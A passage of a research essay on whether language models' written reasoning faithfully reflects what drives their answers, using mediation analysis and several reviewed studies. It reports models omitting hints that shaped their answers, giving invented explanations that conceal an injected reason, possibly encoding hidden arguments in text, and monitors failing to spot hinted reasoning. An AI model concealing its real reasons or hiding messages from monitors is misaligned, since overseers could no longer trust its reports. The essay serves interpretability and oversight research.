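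Suppose such a sentence could appear independently at each of 20 points, and the model answers B if at least two appear. The chance of B is then 26% without the hint and 61% with it. The whole effect passes through the text, so the reasoning fully meets the criterion. But the model might have written each of its sentences without the hint, and none mentions the professor.

The post explains why a model might not mention a hint it used, without assuming that the model intends to deceive. Training rewards reasoning that leads to correct answers, and mentioning a hint usually doesn't help with that. One commenter objected that cutting the reasoning short often leaves the answer unchanged, so not every sentence can be useful. The reply was that checking a hunch can be worthwhile even if it changes the answer on only a few similar problems.

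The post also argues that nudges can do only limited harm. The model can favour a sentence for serving a hidden aim only if it recognises the connection within a single pass through the network, because working it out in writing would expose the aim. That would make long and complicated schemes difficult. The limit is weaker if the text can contain a code, since the text might then appear to argue for A on one ground while conveying a different argument that a human reader can't see. For this reason, nostalgebraist says the pure chain isn't sufficient for faithfulness.

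The system built by Wang and colleagues meets the criterion without making the text more open. They tested the attention block by itself, with no extra training. The block takes effect only after the reasoning is finished, so the model writes the same reasoning it would have written without the block. For Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Easy, a combined score from four tests of faithfulness still rose from 0.165 to 0.627. The improvement is real in that the answer depends more on the reasoning, but a hint that had shaped the reasoning would be just as hard to notice.

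### Where the reasoning ends

Many chains of thought end with a sentence such as "So the answer is B", and the model then gives the letter B. The experimenter decides whether that sentence counts as part of the reasoning or part of the answer, and this choice can determine the result.

Suppose the body of the reasoning favours B in 10% of runs without the hint and 30% with it. The model then writes a closing sentence that names an option, and the final letter always matches it. The chance that the closing sentence names B is:

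| Prompt | Body against B | Body for B |
|---|---|---|
| without the hint | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| with the hint | 0.60 | 0.95 |

The model answers B in 13% of runs without the hint and 70.5% with it, a total effect of 0.575. An experimenter can divide this effect at three places:

| Reasoning ends | NDE | NIE |
|---|---|---|
| before the first word | 0.575 | 0 |
| before the closing sentence | 0.505 | 0.16 |
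| after the closing sentence | 0 | 0.575 |

Most of the hint's effect bypasses the argument about mounds and maize and enters at the closing sentence, even though the reasoning seems perfectly faithful with the last boundary. That result would look the same if the hint had determined the answer before the model wrote anything. In that case, the text would mediate the effect only because the model states the answer and then copies it.

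This weakens any claim based on an indirect effect alone, so researchers should report where the reasoning text ends. A sensible default is to end it before the first sentence that commits to an option, though a model may commit gradually or switch options later. Repeating the transplant at several cutoffs, as *Thought Branches* did, shows how much the effect depends on where the text ends. If nearly all of the indirect effect appears at the last cutoff, the earlier reasoning probably did little to transmit the hint.

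### Incomplete or unfaithful

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They call reasoning faithful only if it is sound, causally relevant and complete. Causal relevance means that reversing a step should change the answer, and completeness means that the reasoning discloses everything that mattered to the answer. The reasoning in one of their examples is unsound. A model miscalculates the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 without mentioning the mistake, so a reader who followed the written steps would get a different answer.

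Barez and colleagues are concerned partly with how other researchers use chains of thought. In a sample of 1,000 recent papers that used them, 244 treated the text as a way to interpret the model. Among medical papers, 16 of 42 did so, as did 17 of 27 papers on autonomous systems. Barez and colleagues still value written reasoning for communication, but want causal tests before anyone relies on it as an explanation.

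Mediation analysis is one such test, mainly of relevance. A direct effect of zero shows only that the influence passed through the text, not that the text is complete. The nudged reasoning above left out the professor even though the direct effect was zero.

Zaman and Srivastava regard that kind of omission as incompleteness rather than unfaithfulness, because a few sentences can't include everything in a computation spread across a network. To test this, they drew 128 samples for each hinted question, kept those that switched to the hinted answer, and estimated the chance that at least one of k such samples would mention the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, this chance reached nearly 0.9 for Gemma-3-4B at k = 16 and stayed below 0.5 for the other two small models. When the hint was metadata or black squares, it hardly rose for any of the three.

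They take the rise as a sign that the model could report the professor's influence but often leaves it out for brevity. However, the chance of at least one mention always rises with more samples. A model that mentions the professor at random in 13% of runs would have an 89% chance of doing so at least once in 16 samples, while one that mentions metadata in 0.2% of runs would have only a 3% chance. Different rates of mention could therefore produce the whole pattern. Someone who reads a single transcript would still have only a 13% chance of seeing the professor mentioned.

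Zaman and Srivastava's stronger argument uses mediation. If reasoning were pure rationalization, with no effect on the answer, the indirect effect would be zero. Their positive estimates for silent reasoning are good evidence against that view. They don't rule out a milder version, in which the model first reaches an answer and then writes a justification that influences its final answer. They also note that models sometimes state their answer within the reasoning, so part of the measured effect could come from copying it.

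The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both recommend causal tests, and Barez and colleagues accept that useful reasoning needn't match the internal computation step by step. They differ over whether leaving out a decisive influence makes reasoning unfaithful. That is a question about what "unfaithful" should mean, so effect sizes can't settle it. In practice, the answer depends on the reader, since an auditor looking for undue influence needs to know about the professor, while a student checking the argument about mounds may not.

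### Injected reasons that models don't acknowledge

A model may follow its reasoning and still give a different account of it afterwards. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* with 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. The models almost always included a particular item in each list, such as Einstein among the scientists. The researchers inserted a reason for leaving that item out at the start of the model's reasoning. The extreme reason was hatred of humans, and the plausible one was milder, such as that pseudoscientific groups had exploited Einstein's name.

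Each of three models generated 100 responses per request under each condition, 45,000 in all. The models were then asked why the item was missing, and a language model judged whether each reply acknowledged the inserted reason.

| Measure | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item listed, no insertion | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Item listed, extreme reason | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
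| Item listed, plausible reason | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Extreme reason acknowledged | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |
| Plausible reason acknowledged | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |

The models often gave another reason, such as wanting to cover a range of scientific fields, instead of citing the inserted one. Hao and colleagues describe this as concealment.

The request stayed the same throughout, so the drop in the first three rows is the effect of an edit, not an indirect effect of the question. The inserted text was also a direct order to omit a named item. Models followed it, which shows that text in this position can control the answer, but shows little about how much they rely on an ordinary reasoning step.

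The rates of acknowledgement may be somewhat too low. Hao and colleagues report 30,000 follow-up replies, one for every response with an insertion, which suggests that they also questioned models that had listed the item and so had no omission to explain. If none of those models' replies counted as an acknowledgement, DeepSeek-R1's rate for plausible reasons among actual omissions would be 35.3 / 56.4, or about 63%. The same correction raises its rate for extreme reasons only to about 7%, so it would still rarely acknowledge those.

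The model's later explanation in this study was unfaithful, but the real cause of the omission was written plainly in its original reasoning. This is a reason to read a model's reasoning instead of asking the model about it afterwards. A high indirect effect through the reasoning doesn't show that the model's later explanations are faithful.

### Harder tasks and greater reliance

How much an answer depends on the reasoning also varies with the task. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took problems that a model had solved correctly, altered one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and let the model continue, then counted how often it answered wrongly. The problems came from GSM8K, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

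| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Gemma's accuracy without any alteration was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9% on the three tests, so it followed errors more often where it was less accurate. The kind of alteration differed between tests, but the pattern also appeared across subjects within MMLU, where the format and alterations were the same. The rate of following errors there ranged from 7.5% on high-school psychology to 53.7% on global facts. DeepSeek's distilled model, trained to reason at length, followed far fewer errors, and its rate didn't rise steadily.

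Jia and Mu also altered numbers in easy and hard arithmetic problems. The altered numbers misled Gemma in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K and 64.5% on multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard. In a regression on 28,584 continuations, task difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the type of alteration for 0.8%. But the type of alteration mattered a great deal on the hard arithmetic problems, where false statements in words misled Gemma in only 18.6% of cases.

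Some of the BIG-Bench Hard figure reflects scoring errors. Two people checked a random sample and found a rate of 24%, compared with 44% under the study's labels, but this was still higher than for MMLU (15%) and GSM8K (0%). The order of the tests therefore seems more reliable than the size of the differences between them.

These results make a single faithfulness score for a model hard to interpret, because the score depends on how difficult the test questions are for that model. Jia and Mu also separate the influence of the text from its accuracy. A model may ignore an altered step on an easy problem even if its original text accurately described how it solved that problem. Because their experiment edits only the text, it doesn't measure an indirect effect.

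### Claims that the effects support

Mediation analysis can support claims about a specific change to the question, for a specific model and a stated boundary between reasoning and answer. If the natural indirect effect is 0.375, the reasoning the model writes because of the professor's hint raises the chance that it answers B by 37.5 percentage points, with the hint removed from the prompt. This can be true even if the reasoning is dishonest or incomplete.

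If the model answers B more often with the professor in the prompt, even though the reasoning is the same word for word, a reader can't find the cause of the difference in that reasoning. The size of this direct effect measures how much a reader could miss. This warning applies to added hints, not to changes in the options or the meaning of the question.

A direct effect close to zero, measured with many texts the model itself writes, supports the claim that the tested hint influences the answer only through the reasoning. A developer could then expect to remove the hint's influence by replacing the reasoning with text written without the hint. A separate test is needed to show whether a monitor would notice the hint.

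In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asks whether reasoning contains enough for developers to monitor models in practice, even if it doesn't always contain everything relevant to a decision. METR's experiments suggest that the reasoning might be sufficient.

*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* reports less encouraging evidence for silent hints. In informal tests, smaller models found nothing wrong with hinted reasoning, and leading models often agreed with its flawed logic even when they could answer the question correctly on their own. A simple classifier using only word frequencies did better, distinguishing hinted from unhinted reasoning with 65% to 75% accuracy. The hinted texts contained fewer words such as "wait" and "maybe", a difference that could show up across many transcripts but would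 be hard to notice in one.
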